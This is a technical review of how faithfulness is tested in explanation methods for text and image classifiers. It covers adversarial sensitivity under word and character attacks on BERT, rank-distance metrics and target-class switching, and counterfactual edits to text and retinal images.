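An attacker can also flip a text classifier's prediction by rewording the text, for example by swapping one word for a near-synonym. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use such attacks to test explanation methods. They explain both the original and the reworded text, and call the distance between the two explanations adversarial sensitivity. They argue that this distance should be large, because if the prediction changes, the model's reasoning must have changed too, and a faithful explanation should show the difference.

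That premise is doubtful, because a linear model reaches both answers with the same weights. The comparison is also flawed, because each explanation is for the predicted class, so the target class switches whenever the prediction flips. With two classes, that switch alone reverses the order of signed scores but doesn't change the order of unsigned ones. This seems to account for most of the differences that Manna and Sett found between methods.

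### Three kinds of attack

The experiments used three datasets: SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative; AG News, which contains news items on four topics; and a set of tweets labelled as hate speech or not. The classifiers trained on each dataset were based on BERT, a widely used language model, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it.

The word attack removes each word in turn to see how much the prediction changes. Starting with the word that matters most, it tries 50 similar words as replacements and keeps the one that moves the prediction furthest. It repeats this with the next word until the label changes or it runs out of candidates. Each replacement must be close in meaning to the original word, and the surrounding passage must stay similar overall. The character attack works much the same way but misspells words instead of replacing them. The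 third attack changes names, places and numbers, which should seldom affect the label.

The word attack cut DistilBERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 91.5% to 8.4%, and the character attack cut it to 21.6%. The third attack rarely worked. In five of six cases, the published accuracy is higher after the attack than before it, so the "after" figures probably give the share of attacked texts that kept their label. If so, the attack changed the label of only about four SST-2 texts in a thousand for DistilBERT and six for BERT, and its results rest on very few examples.

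Manna and Sett kept a reworded text only if the model gave its new class a probability above 70%. They wanted to exclude inputs unlike the training data, which often get low-confidence predictions. The filter also ensures that the reworded texts lie some way beyond the decision boundary, since with two classes the new class's logit must exceed the other's by about 0.85. But neither this filter nor the similarity thresholds can guarantee that a person would give the reworded text its original label, as the definition of an adversarial example requires.

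The hate-speech classifiers were right only 52% and 54% of the time, about as often as guessing, so it's hard to say that an attack fools them. Their low accuracy matters less for testing explanations, because an explanation can be faithful to an inaccurate classifier.

### The distance between two rankings

The distance depends only on how the two explanations rank the tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads. Its formula is

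d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2,

where τ is a rank correlation. Identical rankings have τ = 1 and d = 0, unrelated ones have τ near 0 and d near 0.5, and reversed ones have τ = −1 and d = 1. If there are no ties, d is simply the share of token pairs that the two explanations put in a different order. A distance of 0.77 means that 77% of the pairs changed places.

A misspelt word may split into more tokens than the original, so the two rankings can contain different items. Manna and Sett therefore use a coefficient from Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, which drops every item that is missing from either ranking:

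τ = Σ_i Σ_j a_ij b_ij / (n(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of items that appear in both rankings. The entry a_ij is 1 if the first ranking puts item i above item j or level with it, −1 if it puts i below j, and 0 if i and j are the same item or either is missing. The entries b_ij do the same for the second ranking. An older coefficient also counted missing items in its divisor. Yoo and colleagues show that two rankings with two shared items in opposite order therefore scored only −1/3 if a third item was missing, even though they disagreed completely on the items they shared.

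Manna and Sett don't describe how they match the tokens of the two texts. If they match identical tokens, the replaced words are excluded, and the distance depends only on the words the attack didn't change. If they match by position, a word that splits into two tokens shifts every token after it, and the coefficient compares unrelated words.

### The results, and the erasure tests

The table gives the results for DistilBERT under the word attack, along with two erasure scores on the original SST-2 texts. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the highest-scoring tokens lowers the predicted class's probability, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much keeping only those tokens lowers it, and lower is better. Both scores are averages over several choices of how many tokens to remove or keep.

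| Method | Distance, SST-2 | Distance, AG News | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 | Sufficiency, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| "Integrated Gradient × Input" | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| "Integrated Gradient" | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

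For all six methods, the SST-2 distances match those published for DistilBERT on the tweets to two decimals, which may be a copying error. BERT's distances on SST-2 are similar (0.74 for LIME, 0.71 for SHAP, 0.17 for the gradient), so the overall pattern doesn't depend on the duplicated figures.

LIME and SHAP do well on every measure, but the other methods rank differently on adversarial sensitivity than on erasure. The gradient comes last on adversarial sensitivity and fourth on both erasure scores. Gradient times input has high adversarial sensitivity but the worst erasure scores, and its ranking of the tokens correlates slightly negatively (−0.12) with the effect of removing them one at a time. So a method can do well on adversarial sensitivity while getting the importance of words in the original text badly wrong.

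Manna and Sett take the disagreement as a reason to prefer their own test. They object that erasure treats tokens as independent and produces nonsensical texts. These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the distance between two explanations measures faithfulness.

### Why the prediction can change without new reasoning

Suppose a linear classifier is given "slow plot, wonderful cast". Each word adds some amount to the logit of "positive" and subtracts the same amount from the logit of "negative". The total is 0.7, so the logits are 0.7 and −0.7 and the classifier predicts "positive" with a probability of 80%. An attacker then replaces "wonderful" with "marvellous", which the classifier weights much less. The total falls to −0.9, and the classifier predicts "negative" with a probability of 86%.

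| | Original, explaining "positive" | Reworded, explaining "positive" | Reworded, explaining "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful / marvellous | 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| cast | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| plot | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| slow | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Distance from the original, signed scores | | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Distance from the original, absolute scores | | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The classifier's weights are the same throughout. Only one word's contribution has changed, while "slow", "plot" and "cast" contribute exactly as before. The explanation of "positive" is accurate for both texts and barely changes, with a distance of 0.17. The distance rises to 0.83 only because the last column shows the explanation for the other class.

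The contribution of one word can reasonably be counted as part of the model's reasoning, in which case the reasoning did change. But a faithful explanation should then change only slightly, and a large distance would be a bad sign. The plain gradient may change even less. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) considers a one-layer model whose score is H(w · x), where w is a list of weights and H is a smooth function. Its gradient is H′(w · x) · w, which is always a multiple of the same weights. If H always increases, the gradient ranks the features in the same order for every input, on both sides of the decision boundary.

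BERT is far from linear, and changing one word can alter how it processes all the others. The premise may therefore hold for some of the attacked texts, but a changed label isn't enough to show that it does.

### What happens when the target switches

Reversing one of two rankings turns every agreement into a disagreement, so if switching the target class exactly reverses a method's scores, the distance changes from d to 1 − d (from 0.17 to 0.83 in the example). With two classes, the reversal is exact when the method explains probabilities and, after ordinary training, nearly exact when it explains logits.

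Whether this matters for the published results depends on which class Manna and Sett explained. Their definition scores each token's importance for the model's prediction on that text, so the explained class should change when the prediction does. They computed the explanations with the ferret library, in which one function explains class 1 by default and another explains the predicted class. The results suggest that the explained class did change. If it had stayed the same, small changes to the text should have left the explanations fairly similar, with distances below 0.5. For most methods on the two-class datasets, the distances are well above 0.5, which means the rankings tended to reverse.

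The methods also differ in whether their scores keep a sign. For the plain gradient, ferret calls a function from the Captum library that returns absolute values by default. The other methods keep their signs. With two classes, an unsigned gradient is nearly the same for both classes.

If the reversal was exact, the reported distances for SST-2 tell us roughly what the distances would have been without a switch:

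| Method | Keeps signs? | Reported distance | Implied distance with the target held at the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | Yes | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| "Integrated Gradient × Input" | Yes | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × Input | Yes | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | No | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The gap between LIME and the gradient shrinks from 0.59 to 0.05, and the order of the signed methods reverses. LIME scored highest because its explanation of the original class would have changed least. So on two-class data, a high adversarial sensitivity for a signed method indicates a stable explanation, almost the opposite of what the name suggests.

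The attack on names and numbers is a further check because it usually changes the fewest words. If the distance measured new reasoning, these small changes should give modest distances. If it mostly measured the switch of target, the signed methods should move closer to 1 and the gradient closer to 0. On SST-2, LIME's distance rose to 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.86 for BERT, while the gradient's fell to 0.07 and 0.04. SHAP and gradient times input also moved towards 1 for both models. These results come from few examples.

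On two-class data, the gradient isn't class-sensitive, because an unsigned score can't distinguish a word that favours "positive" from one that favours "negative". It may still accurately show which words affect the prediction. Judging it unfaithful depends on reading it as evidence for a particular class.

### Why "Integrated Gradient" scores about 0.5

Manna and Sett use the name "Integrated Gradient" for an averaged gradient, which leaves out the usual method's multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline. The usual method is named "Integrated Gradient (x Input)" in ferret, and it scored 0.76, while the averaged gradient scored 0.56.

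With BERT, that averaged gradient must give every token a score of zero, whatever the text or class. The model represents each token by a list of several hundred numbers, and the library adds up the signed derivatives for all of them to get the token's score. This sum is the rate at which a logit changes when all the numbers rise by the same amount. But BERT adds information such as the token's position to each list and then normalises it, which includes subtracting the average of the numbers, so a uniform rise has no effect on any logit.

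The library then ranks little more than rounding error, and two unrelated rankings have an expected distance of 0.5. The results are close to this value. For BERT, the distances were between 0.50 and 0.55 on all three datasets and under all three attacks. For DistilBERT, which normally has the same normalising step, they were between 0.52 and 0.58. The correlation with the effect of removing single tokens was also close to zero in every case. A random ranking would also be consistently moderate, which is how Manna and Sett describe the method.

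A tester couldn't repair the plain gradient just by setting the library to keep its signs, because the signed sums would cancel in the same way. Gradient times input avoids this by weighting the derivatives before adding them up.

The signed methods ranked highest, followed by the averaged gradient and then the unsigned gradient. This order holds for both models, all three datasets and all three attacks, except for one tie between the signed methods and the averaged gradient. Signs and cancellation explain the order, so only the smaller differences among the signed methods could be evidence of how well they track the model.

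### Why AG News gives lower scores

On AG News, distances were generally lower for the signed methods and higher for the gradient. Both changes would be expected from switching the target class. With four topics, a word that counts against "sports" doesn't necessarily count for "business", so switching between them should only partly reverse the scores.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the size. Suppose that the weights of K classes add up to zero, all have length 1 and have the same cosine c with one another. The squared length of their sum is then

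K + K(K − 1)c = 0,

so c = −1/(K − 1). That is −1 for two classes and −1/3 for four. For normally distributed scores, τ = (2/π) arcsin(c), which gives a distance of 1 for two classes and about 0.61 for four. DistilBERT's signed methods scored between 0.58 and 0.66 under the word attack, and BERT's between 0.56 and 0.64.

The match shouldn't be taken too literally, because rewording also changes the scores, which pulls the distance towards 0.5. The distance can also move the other way, because a model that gives nearly all the probability to two topics will have nearly opposite explanations for their probabilities, however many topics there are. But the gradient results suggest the same conclusion. The absolute gradients of four logits don't have to match as those of two do, and the gradient's distance was higher on AG News than on the other datasets for both models and all three attacks.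 News items are also longer than sentences from film reviews, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

### The missing controls

Manna and Sett compare explanations only before and after rewordings that flip the prediction. To find out whether the flip itself affects the explanation, a tester would also need equally large rewordings that don't change the prediction. If LIME's explanation of "positive" changes just as much in both cases, the test is measuring the effect of the rewording rather than the flip.

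The word attack replaces one word at a time, so the last version before the label flips may differ from the final one by a single word. A tester could explain the same class for both versions and check whether the explanation changes more at that step than at earlier ones. The steps compared would have to change the logits by similar amounts, because the attack might change them most at the step that flips the label.

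A second control would explain the original text for both classes. In the linear example, the distance between the signed scores is then exactly 1. Rewording lowers the distance to 0.83, so the attack meant to reveal the method's sensitivity reduces its score.

Without these controls, a method could get a perfect score using only the model's prediction. It could rank the words alphabetically when the prediction is "positive" and in reverse when it is "negative". If the attack didn't change the words' alphabetical order, the distance would be 1. Manna and Sett acknowledge that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The linear model suggests that it isn't necessary either, unless the target switches and the scores have signs.

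They avoided attacks that use gradients, so as not to favour gradient methods. A smaller concern is that the word attack may favour LIME and SHAP, because it looks for important words by removing them, which resembles how those methods work. The effect is probably small, since the usual form of Integrated Gradients scored as high as SHAP on SST-2.

### Stability asks for the opposite

Stability requires an explanation to change little when the input changes little. Manna and Sett object to testing it, because an explanation may rightly change when the model's reasoning changes. They are right, but their objection also weakens their own premise, because if a model can reach the same prediction by different reasoning, the label is a poor guide to whether its reasoning changed.

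Strictly, stability and adversarial sensitivity apply to different pairs of inputs, since Bhusal and colleagues define stability only for inputs with the same prediction, while adversarial sensitivity applies only when the prediction flips. The difficulty arises at the decision boundary, where two nearly identical inputs can get different labels. If an explanation of a fixed class changes smoothly, it can't differ much between these inputs, but an explanation of the predicted class can, because the class being explained changes at the boundary. For a linear model with two classes, the signed gradient jumps from w to −w, however small the step across the boundary.

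Recent work on reliability doesn't always separate these cases. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index,

ERI = 1/(1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small changes. Other versions of the index cover redundant features, model updates and gradual shifts in the data. Their first axiom limits how far an explanation may move when the input changes slightly, and it makes no exception for a changed prediction. A signed explanation of the predicted class would break this rule at the boundary even if it were perfectly accurate.

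If the distances on SST-2 were used as Δ, the gradient would have an index of 0.85 and LIME 0.56, the reverse of their order on adversarial sensitivity. Sengupta and colleagues wouldn't use the index this way, because they restrict it to non-adversarial changes, and random noise seldom moves an input across the boundary. They also present the index as a complement to measures of faithfulness. A constant explanation would have Δ = 0 and a perfect index of 1, and it also gets the best possible max-sensitivity.

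Another approach compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output. Bhusal and colleagues studied image classifiers after adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. Under random noise, the saliency maps of these networks were more stable than those of ordinary networks. But they scored higher, which is worse, on Relative Output Stability, which is roughly the change in the map divided by the change in the logits.

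| Dataset | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, adversarial training | Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | Integrated Gradients, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 7.26 | 9.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 4.25 | 4.48 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 5.56 | 5.60 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations less stable relative to the output. They reduced the problem by smoothing the network's feature maps during training, which lowered the ratio of explanation change to logit change for the gradient method on Fashion-MNIST from 13.12 to 11.77. But a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations changed more. Adversarial training is meant to make the output less responsive to small input changes, which shrinks the denominator. If the change in the explanation falls from 2 to 1 while the change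 in the logits falls from 1 to 0.4, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5 even though the explanation has become more stable.

When text is reworded, the change in the explanation can be judged relative to the change in the logits. If the two classes were already close, the label may flip after only a small change in the logits. An explanation of a fixed class can then reasonably stay almost the same.

### Different tests of faithfulness can disagree

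The conflict between adversarial sensitivity and the erasure scores is part of a wider disagreement among criteria for faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

This can happen with the first two, for example, when a classifier gives "truly superb, brilliant" a 95% probability of being positive. "Superb" or "brilliant" alone gives 80%, and so do both together. Adding "truly" to either or both raises the probability to 95%, but "truly" alone gives 50%. One explanation includes only "superb", and the other includes only "truly".

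| Explanation | Probability without the word | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only the word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 95% | 0 | 80% | 0.15 |
| "truly" | 80% | 0.15 | 50% | 0.45 |

"Truly" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and "superb" is better by sufficiency. Both scores are correct, because comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction depends on the word, while sufficiency measures whether the word alone is enough to support it.

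Shanklin and colleagues describe eight such criteria in a common form: which inputs to compare, how to judge the model's response and how to combine the judgements. They conclude that the criteria share a basic idea of faithfulness as an accurate account of the model's behaviour, but that this idea is incomplete until someone decides what the reader should learn from the explanation. The choice of criterion therefore depends on how the explanation will be used.

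The main example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and recent credit applications. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason named. The notice fits the aim of dividing up responsibility, while naming the first two factors instead may better help the applicant find an error or improve the application.

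All eight criteria keep the class fixed when they compare inputs, so none tests class sensitivity. Adversarial sensitivity involves a second class, but it doesn't fit the criteria's scheme. Once the attack has found a rewording that changes the predicted class, the method measures the distance between the two explanations without checking either against the model's scores.

How to judge the gradient also depends on what the explanation is used for. An unsigned gradient can faithfully show which words the prediction is most sensitive to, and it should stay much the same when a two-class prediction flips. Showing which words count towards "negative" requires signed scores, which should reverse when the target switches from "positive" to "negative". In either case, the explanation of a fixed class need not change just because the predicted label did.

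## Realistic counterfactuals: fluent text and edited medical images

Erasure tests delete words or grey out pixels, which often leaves an input unlike anything in the training data. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unusual input. To separate these causes, some researchers use a second model, a generator, to write fluent replacement text or produce a realistic image. But the generator has its own biases, and in some experiments they affect the result at least as much as the explanation method does.

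### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is out of distribution if it doesn't come from the same distribution as the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that explanation methods and the tests of them both rely on such inputs. For example, a tester might hide a word by replacing it with a special mask token. If that token never appeared in training, the model has learned nothing about it, and the model's response may depend on its random initial weights.

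Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, found that the damage from replacing pixels can make an erasure test impossible to interpret. They took saliency maps of medical images, deleted all credit outside the annotated diseased region, and then replaced pixels in order of their remaining credit. The classifier's confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't on any of three datasets. The experiment couldn't show whether the classifier used information outside the region or the damage to the image dominated the result.

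*F-Fidelity* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to remove only a limited random sample of the features at a time so that the input stays closer to the original. Unnatural text can also make language models refuse to answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that synthetic counterfactuals carry the same risk.

### Rewriting the words an attribution ranks highest

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace deleted words with words that keep the text fluent. They study autoregressive language models, which predict each token from those before it. A predictor model classifies the text, and an editor model rewrites it.

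The editor learned from labelled texts with between 5% and 50% of their tokens hidden, restoring the original text from the remaining tokens and the label. Given a different label, it tends to fill the gaps with words that suit the new class.

The test starts with the predictor's top class t and its runner-up f. An attribution method gives every token a contrastive score, S = S_t − S_f. The tester masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and the editor fills the gaps with text for class f. If the prediction doesn't change, the tester masks 20%, and so on up to 50%. For "a warm and funny film", a good attribution selects "warm" and "funny", and the editor might produce "a cold and tedious film". An attribution that selected "a" and "film" would leave the positive words unchanged.

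The score is the average percentage of tokens masked, counting texts that never flip as 50%, so lower is better. The predictor was Gemma-2b, in one version fine-tuned on the three datasets and another that its developers had trained to follow instructions. The table gives the scores over 200 texts per dataset with the smallest of three editors, Pythia-1.4B. SST-2 and AG News were also used in the adversarial attacks, and IMDB is another set of film reviews in two classes. Erasure here zeroes out one token at a time, and KernelSHAP approximates SHAP.

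| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
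| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random tokens | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The gradient norm did best on film reviews with the fine-tuned model, and erasure did best or nearly best on AG News. With the instruction-tuned model, the differences were much smaller, and no method consistently beat random selection on AG News.

Most of the gap comes from how many texts each method flipped. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm flipped 67.5% of texts and random selection flipped 22.5%. Each failure counts as 50% masked, and without the failures both methods average about 26%. This doesn't make them equally good, because the texts that random selection flipped were probably the easy ones, but the score is a weak measure of how precisely a method finds the important words.

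One set of published figures can't be right. With the GPT-J editor and the instruction-tuned model on AG News, random selection reportedly flipped 17% of texts. The 83% that didn't flip would alone bring the average to 41.5%, but the reported average is 39.2%.

### Is the rewritten text normal?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked whether the rewritten texts were in distribution by computing each text's negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the predictor assigns the text a lower probability. They counted a text as out of distribution if its value exceeded that of 99% of the original texts.

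For the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, such texts made up between 0.7% and 2.6% of the two Pythia editors' output, depending on the attribution method, and between 5% and 11% of GPT-J's. Deleting the tokens gave between 20% and 84%, and replacing them with mask tokens gave more than 93%. The rankings of the attribution methods were also similar across the three editors, but inconsistent across the cruder replacements. These results are good evidence that rewriting avoids the most obvious kind of strangeness.

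The check fails for the fine-tuned model. It flagged at most 0.5% of the texts with mask tokens as out of distribution, a smaller share than the 1% of original texts that exceed the threshold by definition. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to odd text. If so, a low percentage for the editors' texts doesn't show that those texts are normal. More generally, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that such checks can never prove a text is in distribution, because that is their null hypothesis, which they can only reject or fail to reject.

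### Finding what flips the class

This test measures whether an attribution finds the words whose replacement flips the class. It doesn't measure whether the attribution changes after the flip, because no attribution is computed for the rewritten text.

The winning method, the gradient norm, would nonetheless fail a target-switch test on any text. It is the size of the gradient of f_t − f_f with respect to a token and, like the unsigned gradient in the tests on reworded text, ignores the sign. Swapping the two classes therefore leaves every score the same.

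Discarding the sign may even help a method on this test. In the toy classifier from the first section, the gradient of f_A − f_B is (2, −2, 0), so x₁ and x₂ tie for first when features are ranked by absolute value. Gradient times input gives (2, −1, 0), which ranks x₂ last because it currently counts against A. But changing either feature by the same amount flips the class, so the test favours methods that show where a change would matter over methods that show what supports the current prediction.

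The poor scores of Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP may have another cause. For these two methods, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh divided each class's score vector by its length before subtracting, while the other methods used the plain difference. If two words contribute 4 and 2 to the top class and 2 and 1 to the runner-up, the plain differences are 2 and 1, but after the division both words score zero. Integrated Gradients also averaged over only five points on its path.

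The rewritten texts could still be used to test class sensitivity. Unlike the near-synonyms in adversarial attacks, "cold and tedious" gives a reader new evidence, as well as the model. A tester could generate explanations for both classes before and after the rewriting, and add the control rewritings that the adversarial tests lacked. The tester would first have to confirm that the new text belongs to the new class, since a changed prediction doesn't prove it. Another model could judge this, and *Truth or Twist?* (2025) groups such judges by how they are related to the generator, for example whether they are the same model, from the same family, or independent.

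The choice of editor can also change the ranking. On IMDB with the instruction-tuned model, the gradient norm flipped 37.5% of texts when Pythia-1.4B was the editor, against 30% for random selection. With GPT-J, it flipped 44%, against 55.5% for random selection. The gradient norm still needed slightly less masking on average with GPT-J, so the two measures rank the methods differently. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the predictor to flip the label. If it can do so from almost any position in the text, the attribution method's choice of tokens has little effect on whether the label flips.

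### Bending the blood vessels of the retina

Realistic image edits are harder to make, but they let a tester change one property that doctors care about. In *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis*, Su, Meidinger and colleagues (2026) changed the shape of blood vessels in photographs of the retina to see how this affects a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes.

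They traced the vessels in a healthy photograph and described them with 200 to 500 short curves. Each curve has two fixed ends and two control points, P₁ and P₂, that determine how it bends. To make the vessels more tortuous, or twisted, they moved the control points in opposite directions:

P₁′ = P₁ + 0.15 · s · α · L · n, P₂′ = P₂ − 0.15 · s · α · L · n.

Here L is the distance between the curve's ends, n is the direction perpendicular to the line joining them, s is randomly 1 or −1, and α is the dose (1, 2 or 4). At α = 4, a straight piece of vessel becomes an S that extends about 17% of the piece's length to either side. An image generator then produced one photograph from the original curves and another from the altered ones, and the classifier scored both.

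The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of disease for starting photographs whose unaltered generated version scored below 0.3. The generator ran either without a text prompt or with one describing diabetic retinopathy.

| Change to the vessels | No prompt (97 photographs) | Disease prompt (190 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tortuosity, dose 4 | +0.625 | +0.311 |
| Tortuosity, dose 2 | +0.136 | −0.031 |
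| Tortuosity, dose 1 | +0.011 | −0.044 |
| 30% of the curves removed | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Width reduced to 55% | −0.020 | −0.059 |
| 30% of vessel pixels removed at random (control) | −0.036 | −0.044 |

Su and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for two networks, EfficientNet-B2 and ResNet-50, on three examples in which the strongest dose raised the probability from below 0.17 to above 0.93. For both networks, the maps were brightest on the twisted vessels rather than on the image's edges or visible flaws in the generated picture. The researchers take this as evidence that the classifiers respond to vessel shape.

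Three examples are too few to show how reliably Grad-CAM finds the altered vessels, and Su and colleagues give no numerical measure of the overlap. Some overlap was also likely because the whole vessel network was altered. For images of the size they used, the last layer of either neural network normally has only 12 × 12 cells, many of which will contain a vessel, so a map could look right just by being bright somewhere near the middle of the retina.

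A stronger test would twist the vessels in one randomly chosen part of each retina and leave the rest unchanged. The tester could then measure, over hundreds of images, how much credit moves to the twisted part, and compare this with the share a class-blind method such as Guided Backpropagation gives that part. The test would also need maps for both classes and control changes like those for text. Even then, the classifier might rely on something else the generator had drawn.

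### How much of the effect comes from the generator?

The retinal study suggests that the generator matters a great deal. The generator redrew the 500 healthy photographs without altering the vessels, and 350 of the resulting images were usable. When it ran without a prompt, only 97 of those 350 scored below 0.3 for disease. The generator had apparently added something that the classifier associates with retinopathy.

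Contrary to what Su and colleagues argue, the generator's bias doesn't cancel just because it affects both images in a pair. Effects on the classifier's probability don't simply add up. Suppose twisting the vessels raises the disease logit by 3 relative to the healthy one. If the difference between the logits starts at −6, the probability of disease rises from 0.2% to 4.7%. If the generator's bias has already raised that difference to −3, the same twist raises the probability from 4.7% to 50%, an increase about ten times as large.

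The generator may also change what it draws around twisted vessels. It learned from photographs of healthy and diseased eyes, so it could have learned to add small haemorrhages where vessels look abnormal. Removing pixels at random is a poor control for this, because it doesn't produce twisted vessels. With the same altered curves, the strongest dose raised the probability over all 500 photographs by 0.432 without a prompt and by 0.079 with the disease prompt. Su and colleagues suggest that the prompt masks the signal from the vessels, but even if that is right, the measured effect depends heavily on how the generator works.

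The results for other diseases raise more doubt. The stroke classifier was barely better than guessing, and tortuosity had almost no correlation with stroke in the data (0.002). Yet twisting the vessels at the strongest dose raised the predicted probability of stroke from 0.001 to 0.338 in 17 photographs. The classifier may have been reacting to vessels unlike those in its training data. The control failed for Alzheimer's disease, where removing just 10% of vessel pixels raised the predicted probability slightly more than twisting the vessels did.

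### Attributions made from the counterfactual itself

Instead of using a counterfactual to test an attribution, one can turn the counterfactual into an attribution by recording what changed. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, do this for photographs of faces. Their generator represents each face as a short list of numbers. They adjust those numbers step by step until the classifier's output for the redrawn face reaches a chosen value, such as 0.75 for "young". Separate models g_a estimate attributes such as lipstick or glasses, and the score of attribute a is

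φ_a = (g_a(x′) − g_a(x)) / (range of a),

where x is the original and x′ the counterfactual. The range is 1 for attributes that are either present or absent.

These scores describe how the picture changed, which may include changes that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier's logit is 5 times the lipstick value, and the generator tends to change hair along with lipstick. If lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and wavy hair from 0.8 to 0.3, their scores are −0.8 and −0.5, although wavy hair is a null feature. The scores can also miss a change that has no label. In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, a counterfactual for perceived gender had much shorter hair, but hair length wasn't among the attributes.

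Geiger and colleagues compared two methods: taking the raw difference between an image and its counterfactual, and running Integrated Gradients with the counterfactual as the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies each change by the classifier's response to it, so in the example it would give lipstick 4 and hair 0. The table shows the share of credit that fell outside the annotated diseased region, so lower is better.

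| Images | Raw difference | Integrated Gradients from the counterfactual | Integrated Gradients from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure recordings of the oesophagus | 87% | 72% | 85% |
| Chest X-rays | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| Brain scans | 89% | 61% | 65% |

Weighting the change by the classifier's response clearly helped, but most of the credit still fell outside the annotated region. These figures measure agreement with doctors' annotations, which the classifier doesn't have to follow. Part of the improvement may also come from where the generator made its changes, because unchanged pixels get no credit however the classifier responds.

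### What makes a good visual counterfactual

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that realism and small changes aren't enough. They also ask for fidelity, understandability and sufficiency. Fidelity means that the counterfactual follows the classifier's main behaviour rather than a local quirk. Understandability means that few features change. Sufficiency means that several counterfactuals reveal different reasons for the classifier's decision.

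To measure fidelity, they train a copy of the classifier to imitate it and count how many of the successful flips also flip the copy. If Δ lists the changes in the image's attributes, understandability is

1 − (average |Δ|, leaving out the largest) / (largest |Δ|).

Changes of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.875, and equal changes score 0. The sufficiency score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the lists of changes for two generated counterfactuals.

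The researchers compared four generators on a classifier for smiling. In the training photographs, they had added a copyright tag that correlated with smiling, so the classifier could use the tag as a shortcut. All numbers are percentages.

| Generator | Flipped the classifier | Of these, also flipped the copy | Understandability | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
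| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| SCE (their own) | 94.0 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 |

DiME flipped nearly as many predictions as SCE, but few of its edits also flipped the copy's prediction, which suggests that most of them behaved like adversarial examples. But the measure favours SCE, which uses a smoothed imitation of the classifier to search for counterfactuals. It would also count a counterfactual as unfaithful if it relied on a real quirk of the original classifier that the copy lacked.

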